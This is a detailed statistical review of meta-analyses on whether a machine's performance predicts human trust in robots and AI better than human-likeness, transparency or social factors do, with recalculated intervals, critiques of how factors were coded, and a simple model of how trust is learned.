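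Performance was not the strongest predictor of trust across human relationships in general. Factors relating to the trusted person had the highest average correlation with perceived trustworthiness (0.34), followed by context (0.28) and the truster's own characteristics (0.27). The gap between the trusted person and the truster was 0.07, compared with 0.25 between automation and its users in 2016. Among the individual factors, membership of the same group had a higher correlation (0.57) than transparency (0.48), expertise (0.41), reliability (0.32) or performance (0.28). In the few experiments, the best predictors were the trusted person's reputation and the closeness between the two people.

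The results differ when one person works for the other. Trust in a subordinate correlated more strongly with reliability (0.58) than with general performance (0.38), good communication (0.35) or team cohesion (0.31). Trust in a supervisor correlated equally with reliability and expertise (both 0.57), and slightly less with personality and reputation (both 0.52).

Most of the machines in the trust literature are more like subordinates than friends or managers, because someone gives them a task and depends on the result. Reliability may therefore matter because of that relationship rather than because the trusted party is a machine. If so, performance should matter less for trust in a chatbot that people use for company than in one that checks their tax return. The comparison is only suggestive, since results vary widely between studies and people often rate both the subordinate's reliability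 and their own trust.

The group's methods had also improved by the time of the human analysis. When a study reported several effects for the same pair of variables, Hancock and colleagues averaged them, so that each sample of people counted once. This would have cut Ross's many anthropomorphism correlations in 2011 to a handful at most. Two coders each took half of the studies, then swapped halves and checked each other's work.

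### Where performance stands in the four analyses of machines

Of the four meta-analyses, the oldest and smallest provides the most specific evidence for performance. The later ones add broader evidence that machine factors matter, but they do not independently confirm the 2011 ranking because they share authors and probably some studies.

| Meta-analysis | Machines | Main result | Where performance ranks |
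|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues, 2011 | Robots | Performance r = 0.34, d = 0.71; attributes r = 0.03, d = 0.47 | First in both analyses, with a smaller lead in the experiments |
| Schaefer and colleagues, 2016 | Automation | Automation factors r = 0.41, g = 0.53; human factors r = 0.16, g = 0.49 | Machine factors lead in correlations and nearly tie with human factors in pairwise comparisons; performance alone not shown in the abstract |
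| *Evolving Trust in Robots*, 2021 | Robots | Robot factors ahead of human factors; significant factors in every category | Performance and attributes both strong; their order not shown in the abstract |
| *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, 2023 | AI | All categories significant | Reliability and anthropomorphism both predict trust; their order not shown in the abstract |

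## How secure the gap is statistically

Performance has its clearest lead in the 2011 meta-analysis, whose tables contain the figures needed to check it. The recalculations below use those tables and the Army report's list of effects, and do not appear in the papers. They show that a gap as large as the one between performance and attributes could easily arise by chance among so few studies with such different results.

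### The correlations

A 95% confidence interval for an average extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. For k studies of similar weight, the standard error is roughly √(V/k), where V is the variance of a single study's result. Hancock and colleagues put the variance from sampling error at 0.01 for the performance correlations. With five studies, the standard error is √(0.01/5), or about 0.045. This gives a margin of ±0.09, which matches the published interval of 0.25 to 0.43. The team counted each study once. If it had treated all 19 correlations as independent, the interval would have been about half as wide.

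But the published intervals account only for sampling error. The same table gives a total variance of 0.43 for the performance effects and 0.08 for the attribute effects. Using those variances in the formula makes the intervals much wider.

| Category | Studies (k) | Mean | Published interval | Recalculated interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (r) | 5 | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 | −0.23 to 0.91 |
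| Attributes (r) | 5 | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.15 | −0.22 to 0.28 |
| Human factors (r) | 7 | 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.19 | −0.19 to 0.37 |
| Environmental factors (r) | 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 | −0.22 to 0.44 |
| Attributes (d) | 8 | 0.47 | 0.28 to 0.65 | 0.12 to 0.82 |
| Environmental factors (d) | 5 | 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.71 | 0.07 to 0.87 |

Two averages can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to test the gap itself. If the averages are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. With sampling error alone, that is about 0.08. The gap of 0.31 is then about four standard errors, and one that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. With the full variance, the standard error is 0.32, about the same size as the gap, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in three.

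The correlations are too few and too varied to rank performance and attributes, or to show that they are equally important. The interval for the gap runs from −0.32 to 0.94, and a true gap of 0.62 would fit the data as well as no gap.

The recalculation is approximate. With five studies, the multiplier should be nearer 2.8 than 1.96, which would widen the intervals further. The upper limit for performance would then exceed 1, the highest possible correlation, so the formula is clearly unreliable here. The two averages also aren't fully independent, because two studies totaling 411 people contributed to both. The gap would be about 1.15 standard errors if the errors in those studies were perfectly positively correlated, and about 0.85 if they were perfectly negatively correlated.

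The variance of 0.43 may also be a misprint. The performance correlations range from −0.44 to 0.86 with a mean of 0.34, so their weighted variance can't exceed about 0.41. The team may instead have calculated it on Fisher's z, a scale that stretches out correlations near −1 and +1, in which case the gap is still about one standard error wide. Averaging the listed correlations within each of the five papers gives a variance of 0.26 across papers. That makes the gap 1.2 standard errors wide, well short of the usual threshold of about two.

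The correlational ranking also depends on how the studies are weighted. When results vary this much, a random-effects analysis gives the studies nearly equal weight. With equal weights, the mean correlations in the Hancock and colleagues list are 0.28 for attributes, 0.25 for performance, 0.21 for human factors and 0.07 for the environment, so performance is no longer first. The lead of 0.03 for attributes has a standard error of about 0.26, so it is not evidence that attributes predict trust better than performance does.

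### The experiments

The experimental interval for attributes also widens, to between 0.12 and 0.82, which includes the performance estimate of 0.71. The true attribute effects probably also vary a lot. If they follow a normal distribution with the residual variance in the table, 0.19, about three in ten are larger than the average effect of performance. A designer who picks the right attribute could therefore increase trust more than one who makes a typical improvement in performance.

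The two experiments on performance found almost the same effect, 0.71 and 0.74, but two results are a poor guide to what a third would be. If performance effects varied between studies as much as attribute effects do, the interval for performance would run from 0.02 to 1.40. Performance's 0.24 lead over attributes would then be only 0.6 standard errors.

Both experiments also tested attributes, which allows a fairer comparison within each study. Performance led by 0.65 in Ross's dissertation and by 1.01 in the bystander study, an average of 0.83. This is the strongest evidence for the ranking in the 2011 data, but with only two gaps to average, the 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 3.1.

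The larger of the two gaps also depends partly on the signs of the effects. Most of the attribute effects in these two studies compare types of robot, or a robot with a person, so the choice of which direction counts as positive is arbitrary. In the bystander study, three large negative effects cancel three smaller positive ones. Without the signs, its attribute effects average 0.54 and its performance effects 0.82, so the gap falls from 1.01 to 0.28, while Ross's gap hardly changes. Dropping the signs exaggerates small effects, because random error then always counts as positive, but it does this for both attribute and performance effects.

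The other main defence is that the performance estimate is nearly the same in both designs, at r = 0.34 in the correlations and 0.33 after conversion from the experiments. Comparing the designs is sound in principle, because a general liking for a machine could inflate the correlations but not the experimental effects. However, the correlational estimate has a standard error of almost 0.3, so such close agreement is mostly luck, and a correlation of 0.10 or 0.60 would have been unsurprising. The agreement also doesn't show that performance is a stronger predictor than attributes, for which the two designs give different estimates.

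### How large a difference the researchers tested

More studies would make the averages more precise, but effect sizes would still depend on how far apart each experiment sets its conditions. If trust rose by 0.03 standard deviations for every percentage point of reliability, comparing a machine that is right 60% of the time with one that is right 95% of the time would give d = 1.05. Comparing 90% with 95% would give d = 0.15. The first is more than twice the average attribute effect of 0.47, and the second is less than a third of it.

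The correlation also depends on how much reliability varies among the machines in a study. The same response of trust to reliability produces a correlation of about 0.51 when the standard deviation of reliability is 20 percentage points, but only 0.09 when it is three points.

In Ross, for example, trust differed by about one standard deviation between the 75% and 95% aids, or 0.05 per percentage point. If the relation is linear, comparing 85% with 95% would have produced an effect of about 0.5, about equal to the average for attributes, and comparing 90% with 95% would have produced only about 0.25. Ross had a good reason to choose levels far apart, since the experiment was meant to show how working with a poor aid affects trust in a good one. The problem comes when a meta-analysis treats the result as the general effect of reliability on trust.

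For reliability, researchers can correct for this by reporting the change in trust per percentage point of reliability, as long as they also check whether the relationship is linear. Appearance and personality have no such unit. One study gives a robot better social skills, another replaces the robot with a different model, and nobody can say which change is larger or how many points of reliability either is worth. Researchers could ask participants how reliable and how human-like each machine seemed, and compare manipulations that shifted these ratings equally. That would put the two kinds of manipulation on a common scale of perception, though not of engineering effort or cost.

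Narrow ranges probably weaken the measured effects of human factors as well. The average participant in Ross's main experiment was 21 years old, with a standard deviation of five years, so age was unlikely to predict trust. The range of cultures studied may also be too narrow. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2024) mapped 1,156 articles and found that Western and Global Northern perspectives shape the field.

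The ranking could still hold despite this objection if the ranges in the experiments match those in real life. Early robots did fail often, and a difference of 20 percentage points between two of them is plausible. If machines differ a lot in reliability and only slightly in manner, performance will explain more of the differences in trust between them. But a meta-analysis of laboratory effects can't establish that claim without a survey of the machines people use. The claim would also have to be checked again as machines improve. In the invented example, a rise in reliability from 95% to 99% adds only 0.12 standard deviations of trust.

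### Where the category boundaries fall

Hancock and colleagues drew up their list of factors in advance, from earlier literature and expert advice, so there is no reason to think they fitted the categories to the result. But other researchers divide the influences on trust differently. Hoff and Bashir sort them into dispositional, situational and learned ones, and McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, organise them around what makes a person vulnerable to a robot. Neither scheme is built around the distinction between performance and attributes.

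Even within the 2011 scheme, a few debatable classifications can change the order. The four correlations for level of automation arguably belong with attributes. Proximity is classed as an attribute of the robot, but it could equally be classed as part of the setting, since the same robot can be in the room or on a screen. The table shows the effect of each change when all studies are weighted equally.

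| Coding | Performance | Attributes | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations, as published | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Correlations, level of automation moved to attributes | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Experiments, as published (d) | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Experiments, proximity moved to environment (d) | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.73 |

Reclassifying four correlations puts attributes far ahead of performance in the correlational results. In the experiments, moving proximity from attributes to the environment almost removes the effect of attributes, but it also raises the environment to a tie with performance. The experimental result for performance is more robust than the correlational one, since performance ranks first or ties for first with or without that change. It also hardly depends on whether a robot's speed counts as performance, because Ross's reliability effects alone average 0.71.

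The 2011 data don't support ranking performance above attributes even for reliability and anthropomorphism, which everyone agrees belong to performance and attributes respectively. Three papers supply correlations for reliability and three for anthropomorphism, and with equal weights the averages are 0.04 and 0.07. Some of the anthropomorphism figures describe users. None of the experiments in the analysis tested anthropomorphism, so they can't supply the missing evidence.

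### Studies that are missing

Publication bias arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published than studies that find no effect. It affects the ranking only if it inflates one category more than another, which could happen in either direction. A researcher who finds that reliability has no effect on trust may assume the experiment went wrong and leave it unpublished. But a paper about a robot's personality is also easier to publish if the personality affects trust.

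Hancock and colleagues report no test for publication bias. The common tests check whether small studies show larger effects than big ones, and the usual advice is to have at least ten studies, so they could have learned little from testing their five correlational studies and nothing from testing their two experiments. If a third experiment of average size had found no effect of performance, the mean experimental effect would have fallen from 0.71 to 0.47, the same as the figure for attributes.

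The team also had to leave out six papers that lacked the figures needed to calculate an effect, a substantial loss when only 19 remained. Such omissions can bias the results, because researchers often report full statistics for significant findings and only mention the others. Selective reporting is a particular risk in exploratory work, where researchers measure many things and then decide which to write about. Benk and colleagues found that exploratory methods still predominate in research on trust in AI.

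The 2011 search partly guarded against publication bias by covering dissertations and Army technical reports as well as journals, and one of the two performance experiments came from a dissertation. The analysis also includes several negative correlations between reliability and trust, which would not appear if only successes had been published. Publication bias is a reason to doubt the size of the lead, but there is no direct evidence that it created the lead.

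### Four analyses by overlapping teams

Agreement between these meta-analyses does less than usual to offset the weaknesses of each one, because the teams overlap. Peter Hancock co-wrote all four analyses of trust in machines. Schaefer and Chen worked on the first two, James Szalma on the second and third, and Kaplan, Kessler and Brill on the last two. Hancock and Szalma also supervised Ross's dissertation.

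The data overlap as well. Schaefer and colleagues describe their analysis as an expansion of the 2011 one. *Evolving Trust in Robots* cites eight of the papers that supplied effects in 2011. A citation doesn't prove that a paper supplied data again, but an update would normally reuse the earlier studies, and it might repeat any mistakes in how the team had classified them.

A set of m equally precise estimates, with a correlation of c between each pair, carries as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)c) independent estimates. The correlation between these four analyses is unknown, but if it were 0.5 for each pair, they would carry as much information as 1.6 independent analyses.

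Shared authorship is not evidence of bias, and an update is supposed to build on earlier data. The group's later results also count in its favour, because they did not simply repeat the first. In 2016, it reported a near-tie between machine and human factors in the pairwise comparisons, and *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* lists anthropomorphism among the significant predictors. Researchers determined to protect their original ranking would probably not have drawn attention to such findings. But the four analyses can't replace a check by other researchers who search for studies and sort them in their own way.

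### An analysis that could settle it

None of these problems is beyond the reach of current methods. The most direct solution is a multilevel model, which analyses every effect at once while allowing for the fact that effects from the same study resemble each other. In its simplest form, it is

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁Pᵢⱼ + uⱼ + wᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is effect i in study j, and Pᵢⱼ is 1 if the effect concerns performance and 0 if it concerns an attribute. β₀ is the average attribute effect, and β₁ is the gap between performance and attributes. The other terms represent differences between studies (uⱼ), differences between effects within a study (wᵢⱼ), and sampling error (eᵢⱼ). The analyst would also let the gap vary from study to study and allow for correlated errors when the same people supply several effects.

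The model estimates β₁ with its own confidence interval, so a ranking doesn't have to be judged by comparing two separate averages. A dissertation with 11 performance correlations would no longer count as 11 independent studies, and studies that test both factors would contribute a direct comparison. The analyst should estimate correlations and experiments separately, and could also add the size of each reliability difference to the model and repeat the analysis with the disputed antecedents in different categories. Coders who don't know the results should decide on those categories, and the team should publish its plan before it begins.

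Such an analysis would need many more studies than existed in 2011. If results vary as much as the published variances imply, and each study tests only one category, an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.31 between correlations would require about 42 studies per category. With the lower variance of 0.26 for performance, it would require about 28. For a gap of 0.10, which the 2011 experiments suggest after conversion, it would require roughly 270 to 400 per category.

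There are probably enough studies to test the larger gap reliably. Benk and colleagues' 1,156 articles all measure trust in AI, although many will have tested neither performance nor attributes, or will lack usable statistics. For the smaller gap, the most useful studies are experiments that vary both a machine's performance and one of its attributes. Comparing the two effects within a study removes much of the variation that makes the 2011 averages uncertain.

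## What meta-analyses by other teams find

Other teams have not reproduced the original ranking. In the largest independent meta-analysis of trust in AI, performance predicts trust, but no better than human-likeness or transparency does. A Chinese team found that performance predicted trust in AI assistants about as well as social factors did. Two more teams found that people's willingness to use AI instead of a human, which is not the same as trust, depends partly on how capable the AI is. The results differ because the teams classified performance differently, measured different outcomes and covered different periods.

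### The largest independent analysis

Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, pooled 592 effects from 120 studies in 104 articles. The search covered seven databases up to April 2023, before research on generative AI such as ChatGPT became common. Yu and a co-author separately coded the same 30% of the articles, agreed closely, and then divided the rest. They excluded 67 articles that did not report enough statistics.

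The results are corrected correlations (ρ). Unreliable questionnaires make correlations look weaker than they are, so Yu adjusted each one upwards to compensate. The correction raises the correlation for performance only from 0.23 to 0.24, but it raises the one for attitude towards technology from 0.58 to 0.65.

| Antecedent | Studies (k) | People | ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability | 8 | 2,389 | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
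| Attitude towards technology | 8 | 2,603 | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.93 |
| Social influence | 9 | 3,497 | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| Information quality | 23 | 4,566 | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.48 |
| Anthropomorphism | 27 | 10,816 | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Interaction quality | 11 | 2,293 | 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.53 |
| Transparency | 66 | 13,268 | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 |
| Performance | 68 | 24,906 | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
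| Experience with AI | 24 | 6,924 | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Age | 22 | 5,686 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

Social influence here means the user's belief that people who matter to them think they should use the AI. Attitude towards technology includes attachment to gadgets and readiness to try new ones.

More studies cover performance than any other antecedent, and its interval is well above zero, so there is little doubt that it is associated with trust. But its average is the lowest of the five features of AI in the table. The average for anthropomorphism is 0.08 higher, or about 1.4 standard errors if the two averages are independent, which is too little to settle their order. Information quality is about two standard errors higher than performance, which is borderline. Social influence and perceived ability are higher by far more than chance could plausibly explain, although the same people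 rate both the AI's ability and their trust in it, which may inflate that association.

A few outlying studies also affect the order. Without one study of chatbots, the figure for anthropomorphism falls to 0.28, and without another outlier, the figure for transparency falls to 0.25. Removing the outlier for performance leaves performance at 0.24. The three figures are then within 0.04 of each other.

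The true correlations vary widely around these averages, with a standard deviation that Yu estimates at 0.25 for both performance and anthropomorphism. If both are normally distributed, performance would have the higher correlation in about two out of five randomly chosen pairs of settings. In about one setting in six, people would trust a better-performing AI no more than a worse one, or even less.

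Human factors differ too much in how strongly they correlate with trust to be ranked meaningfully as a group. Age, gender, education and the five standard personality traits all have correlations of 0.11 or less in size, while a general propensity to trust others reaches 0.25 and attitude towards technology 0.65. The figure for attitude is uncertain, because Yu's range for the middle 80% of true correlations runs from 0.18 to 1.11, and a correlation can't exceed 1.

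Small studies of performance tend to report larger correlations with trust than big ones (p = 0.004), a pattern that publication bias can produce. Studies of anthropomorphism don't show this pattern. A second check, which estimates how many studies are missing from the literature, found none missing for performance, and Yu concludes that publication bias is unlikely overall. If there is any, the true correlation for performance is probably below 0.24.

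### Correlational and experimental studies

Performance looks like a much stronger predictor of trust in correlational studies than in experiments. Yu compares the two designs only for the antecedents where they seemed to differ. Three other antecedents that affect the ranking also look weaker in experiments.

| Antecedent | ρ in correlational studies (k) | ρ in experimental studies (k) |
|---|---|---|
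| Performance | 0.36 (38) | 0.15 (29) |
| Transparency | 0.47 (5) | 0.25 (61) |
| Interaction quality | 0.42 (6) | 0.09 (5) |
| Experience with AI | 0.47 (5) | 0.09 (19) |

The correlation for performance is close to the 0.34 that Hancock and colleagues found for robots in 2011. The experimental effect is equivalent to a d of about 0.30, less than half of their 0.71. A lower average from 29 studies is unsurprising, because Ross's widely spaced levels of reliability helped raise the earlier figure.

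The table also shows that the overall averages are not directly comparable, because over half of the performance studies are correlational, while only five of the 66 transparency studies are. If the performance studies had the same mix of designs as the transparency studies, their average would be about 0.17 instead of 0.24, clearly below the average for transparency.

Yu calls the difference between designs significant for performance because the intervals don't overlap (0.25 to 0.47 and 0.09 to 0.20), but the formal test in the same table shows no reliable difference (F = 0.27). The two calculations may weight the studies differently. The label "experimental" also describes the study as a whole, so it doesn't necessarily mean that researchers manipulated the factor being related to trust. Nineteen of the 24 results for experience with AI come from experimental studies, even though researchers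 can't assign participants their past experience. Some of the experimental results for performance may also be ratings that participants gave during an experiment about something else. The 0.15 is therefore not a clean estimate of how trust changes when researchers change a system's accuracy.

Whether a study took place online or offline may also matter. The correlation between performance and trust was 0.40 in seven offline studies and 0.21 in 51 online studies. But the offline studies had only 638 participants in total, and the difference was not statistically significant.

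### What counts as performance

Yu's performance category includes perceived usefulness and ease of use as well as accuracy and reliability. An AI can be easy to use and often wrong, so including ease of use could well dilute the result for performance. Yu also counts the precision and richness of the AI's information as information quality, but many readers would call them performance, at least for a system whose whole job is to provide information.

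Merged, the two categories have an average of only 0.26 when weighted by number of participants, because performance has so many more of them. This is still below the average for anthropomorphism, but the difference is too small to mean much.

Coding has a bigger effect on the results of *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which covers trust in AI assistants that converse by text or voice. It includes 65 articles with 106 effects and 44,803 participants, and reports correlations with trust.

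| Antecedent | r |
|---|---|
| Social influence | 0.445 |
| Social presence | 0.440 |
| Product performance | 0.430 |
| Perceived usefulness | 0.421 |
| Perceived ease of use | 0.315 |
| Anthropomorphism | 0.281 |
| Perceived risk | −0.344 |

Zhang and colleagues treat social presence, the sense of being with a social being, as separate from anthropomorphism, and performance then leads anthropomorphism by 0.15. But Yu's anthropomorphism category includes social presence, and Yu's performance category includes usefulness and ease of use. Regrouping the Chinese results into Yu's categories and taking a simple average within each gives 0.39 for performance and 0.36 for anthropomorphism, which reduces the lead to 0.03.

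The correlations are rough. Where a study reported only a regression coefficient, β, Zhang's team converted it to a correlation with r = 0.98β + 0.05 (for positive values). But a regression coefficient is adjusted for the other predictors in the study's model. If the model includes both anthropomorphism and social presence, for instance, the coefficient for anthropomorphism excludes any trust it creates by making the assistant feel like company. The converted figures therefore depend partly on what else each study measured.

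Zhang's team also found that the order depends on what people use the assistant for. In practical settings, such as healthcare and finance, performance correlated with trust at 0.577 and anthropomorphism at only 0.158. For household and retail assistants, which the team classed as serving enjoyment, anthropomorphism had a slightly higher correlation than performance, 0.348 to 0.289. That difference of 0.06 could be chance, but the change between settings is large, and the team found it significant for both performance and anthropomorphism. This fits the idea that reliability matters most when someone gives a machine a job and depends on the result. The classification is a little crude, though, since people who ask a retail assistant for a recommendation also depend on its quality.

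Performance correlated more strongly with trust than anthropomorphism did in both Eastern and Western countries. The correlation for performance was 0.485 in Eastern countries and 0.227 in Western ones, and for anthropomorphism it was 0.346 and 0.177. Both correlations were about twice as large in the Eastern samples, so a pooled figure for either will depend on where the studies took place.

A third example of the coding problem is a meta-analysis by McKenna and colleagues of 21 robot studies published between 2011 and mid-2020. They sorted the studies by what made the participants vulnerable. The average effect on trust was g = 0.49 when people had to rely on a robot without knowing how competent it was. It was 0.26 when the robot asked for personal information, about the same in economic games with money at stake, and 0.13 when people were close to a large, heavy robot. Only the first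 effect was significantly above zero, and the team concluded that research should concentrate on improving robots' performance where users are unsure of it.

The data do not fully support this conclusion. The four averages did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.53), and one average can be significant and another not even when the two don't reliably differ. The first group is also named for the users' uncertainty, not for what the experimenters changed. Several of its studies varied the robot's voice, gaze or conversation, and one compared a robot with a tablet. Hancock and colleagues would have classed most of these as attributes. One study in the group tested something close to performance by comparing a robot whose algorithm could learn with one whose algorithm could not. It found a very large effect (g = 3.03), and McKenna's team dropped it as an outlier. The remaining studies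 are better evidence about social behaviour in uncertain situations than about reliability.

### Trust, acceptance and aversion

Performance also seems to matter less for people's behaviour than for the trust they report. In Yu's analysis, its correlation with trust is 0.28 when studies measured trust as an attitude, 0.23 when they measured an intention to act, and 0.14 when they measured behaviour such as following the AI's advice. The intervals for attitudes (0.19 to 0.38) and behaviour (0.08 to 0.19) meet only at 0.19, but the formal test again showed no significant difference. In Ross's experiment with decision aids, by contrast, reliance followed reliability more closely than trust ratings did. Behaviour ranges from copying a recommendation to monitoring the system, and performance may affect these differently.

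Acceptance is further removed from trust, because it involves a comparison. A patient may trust a diagnostic AI and still prefer a doctor. In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) combined 287 effects from 136 experiments in which people responded to an AI or to a human doing the same task. Each effect measures how much people favoured the AI over the human, in their attitudes or their choices. On average, people slightly favoured the human (d = −0.15, interval −0.22 to −0.08).

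Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, asked a similar question about aversion, or resistance, to AI. They pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people and found an average d of −0.21. Both teams then looked at which features of an AI went with a better or worse response, and the table shows how much d changed with each.

| Feature of the AI | Li and colleagues | Zehnle and colleagues |
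|---|---|---|
| Better than a human at the task | +0.48 | +0.42 (compared with a worse AI) |
| Reliable, with few errors | −0.08 | – |
| Human-like | −0.38 | +0.16 |
| Acts with little human control | −0.34 | −0.23 |
| Explains how it works | −0.26 | −0.01 |

In the first column, the effects of capability, human-likeness and acting without human control are significant. In the second, only performance and autonomy are.

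Capability has the largest effect in Li's analysis, which is the best support for the performance claim from any outside team. But Li and colleagues coded an AI as capable only if people saw it as better than humans at the task, and only 21 of the 287 effects met that condition. Their capability variable is therefore closer to perceived ability than to actual performance. The result is also partly circular, because their measure of acceptance includes favourable beliefs about what the AI can do. In absolute value, the effect of capability is 0.10 larger than that of human-likeness, a difference of about half a standard error if the two estimates are independent.

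Reliability, by contrast, made no detectable difference. The interval around its estimate runs from about −0.22 to 0.07, which leaves little room for a substantial benefit. The team had expected it might not help. A reliable system is easier to predict, but people may think that it repeats its mistakes and that human mistakes are random and avoidable. The comparison with humans could also explain the result, because a low error rate doesn't make an AI better than a human who also makes few errors, and so gives people no reason to switch.

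In the analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, aversion to AI shrank as the AI's performance improved. The average d was −0.53 when the AI was worse than the human, −0.23 when it was equally good, and −0.11, not reliably different from zero, when it was better. On average, people did not prefer the better AI, though they no longer seemed averse to it. Most of the improvement came between worse and equal performance. The difference between equal and better was only 0.12, about one standard error, so the data are consistent with no further improvement.

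Physical form had a larger effect than performance in the same data. People responded much worse to robots (−0.83) than to algorithms (−0.24). That difference of 0.59 is larger than the 0.42 between the best and worst performers. Only 13 of the 440 effects concerned robots, so this ranking is uncertain too.

The two teams asked nearly the same question about human-likeness but reached different results. Li's estimate of its effect is −0.15 and not significant when human-likeness is the only predictor, and −0.38 when the model also adjusts for 21 other features of the AI, the task, the users and the study. Zehnle's team found a small positive effect that could easily be chance. Li's data include 18 human-like cases and Zehnle's include 49, so neither result is strong evidence that human-likeness makes people reject AI.

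If human-likeness did make people less willing to use AI, that would not contradict Yu's positive correlation with trust. A friendly face might lead people to trust a chatbot more than a plain one, but also remind them that they would rather talk to a person. Both meta-analyses of willingness to use AI also compare different studies, so the capable or human-like AIs may have differed from the others in other ways, such as their tasks.

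### The size of the rival effects

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) is the main source on social cues in robots from outside the original group. It covers 44 effects on trust, with 4,147 participants. Cues such as voice, appearance and movement had a small effect overall, but facial expressions and movement had medium to large effects. As with physical proximity in the 2011 data, a few attributes can have large effects even when the average is low.

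Human-like features may also have opposite effects on different kinds of trust. In *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021) separated trust in a robot's competence from social trust, such as the belief that it will keep a promise. They found tentative evidence in 20 studies that children had less trust in the competence of more human-like robots. Many of the studies were too small to detect modest effects, and children may judge robots differently from adults. Still, if human-likeness lowers one kind of trust and raises the other, a questionnaire that mixes the two could show no effect.

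Explanations are the most thoroughly tested alternative to performance in Yu's data. The transparency category covers explanations of an AI's decisions and other information about how it works. Its experimental correlation with trust is 0.25 (a d of about 0.52), and its interval, 0.20 to 0.30, barely meets the one for performance. This may be partly because researchers have usually compared giving an explanation with giving none, the largest possible contrast, while differences in accuracy can be of any size.

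The benefit does not seem to extend to acceptance. Knowing how an AI works made no reliable difference in Li's analysis or in Zehnle's, though they had only 7 and 13 relevant effects. Knowing what data the AI uses had a slightly larger effect in Li's analysis, a gain of 0.14 that fell just short of significance. An explanation may make people more comfortable with an AI they already use without persuading them to choose it over a human.

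Yu also found some evidence that too much trust can harm performance. In four results from two articles, people who trusted an AI more did worse at the task they shared with it, with a correlation of −0.38. In one task, designing nutritious meals, the more trusting participants relied more on the AI's wrong predictions. The effect of trust on performance depends on how often the AI is wrong, and two articles are too few to show that trust usually does harm.

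### The period studied

Responses to AI have changed over the years these analyses cover. In Zehnle's data, the average d rose from −0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 for those from 2020 on. Judgements of AI's competence or performance rose steadily, from −0.51 before 2010 to 0.02 in the latest period, so people in recent studies rated AI about as highly as humans. Feelings about AI were close to neutral before 2010 (−0.09), fell to −0.72 in the early 2010s and had recovered only to −0.17 in the latest period. Li and colleagues found a slower rise in acceptance, of about 0.02 a year.

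This could eventually weaken performance as a predictor of who trusts AI. If nearly everyone comes to see AI as competent, differences in perceived competence will explain less of the variation in trust, and feelings or social influence will explain more. Yu's data show no sign of this so far. The correlation between performance and trust did not vary significantly with the year of publication, although the figures for transparency and social influence did.

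The search period also explains less of the disagreement between Yu and Zhang's team than it first seems to. Zhang's search ended in July 2024, 15 months after Yu's, and included generative AI. Zhang's team found a correlation of 0.43 between performance and trust, compared with Yu's 0.24. But many of the studies Zhang's team used were surveys analysed with regression-type models, so it is fairer to compare their result with Yu's 0.36 for correlational studies. The difference in coding could explain the remaining gap of 0.07. Neither search is recent enough to show how people respond to the much more capable systems of 2026.

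### Trust between people

Yu's correlation of 0.24 between performance and trust in AI is close to the 0.28 that Hancock's group found for trust between people. Social influence correlates with trust in AI as strongly as shared group membership does with trust in people (both 0.57). On these figures, performance matters about as much for trust in AI as for trust in people, and social ties or the opinions of others matter more in both cases. The measures are not identical, so the close match is partly coincidence, but the figures don't support the idea that trust in machines is unusually sensitive to performance.

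A machine's perceived motives matter little to how much people trust it, which may be peculiar to machines. In a standard theory of trust between people, which Yu adopts, we trust those we believe to be able, benevolent and honest. For AI, the correlation with trust is 0.70 for perceived ability, but only 0.27 for benevolence and 0.20 for integrity. People may not think an AI has intentions, or they may attribute any bad ones to the company behind it. Most of the systems in these studies also gave advice or carried out a task, as a subordinate does. People would have more reason to care about the honesty of an AI that they confide in or that negotiates for them.

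## Experiments that change how well the machine works

Experiments that randomly assign people to better or worse machines leave little doubt that performance affects reported trust. It is less clear that performance affects trust more than other factors do. In several experiments, people kept using or obeying a machine regardless of how well it worked.

### How people learn from a machine's performance

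Psychologists usually explain the effect of performance as a form of learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe this process between people in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, and see trust in machines as similar. A person starts with an expectation based on past experience, social influences and a general readiness to trust. The person then sees what the other party does, and raises or lowers trust depending on how the outcome compares with the expectation. The new level of trust becomes the expectation for the next encounter.

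A simple model with invented numbers shows how trust could change after each success or failure. Let T be the user's trust, measured as their estimate of the chance that the machine will get the next task right. A success raises T by a(1 − T) and a failure lowers it by bT, so a surprising outcome changes trust more than an expected one. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, a failure changes trust three times as much as an equally surprising success. A user who starts at 0.80 goes up to 0.82 after a success but down to 0.56 after a failure. After that failure, the user needs eight successes in a row to get back to 0.80.

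If the machine is right a share p of the time, average trust settles at

T = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

When successes and failures count equally, trust settles at p, the machine's reliability. With the weights above, it settles at 0.75 for a machine that is right 90% of the time and at 0.44 for one that is right 70% of the time. Users trust both machines too little, and a 20-point gap in reliability becomes a 31-point gap in trust. So if failures do weigh more than successes, performance will affect trust more than it would if they counted equally.

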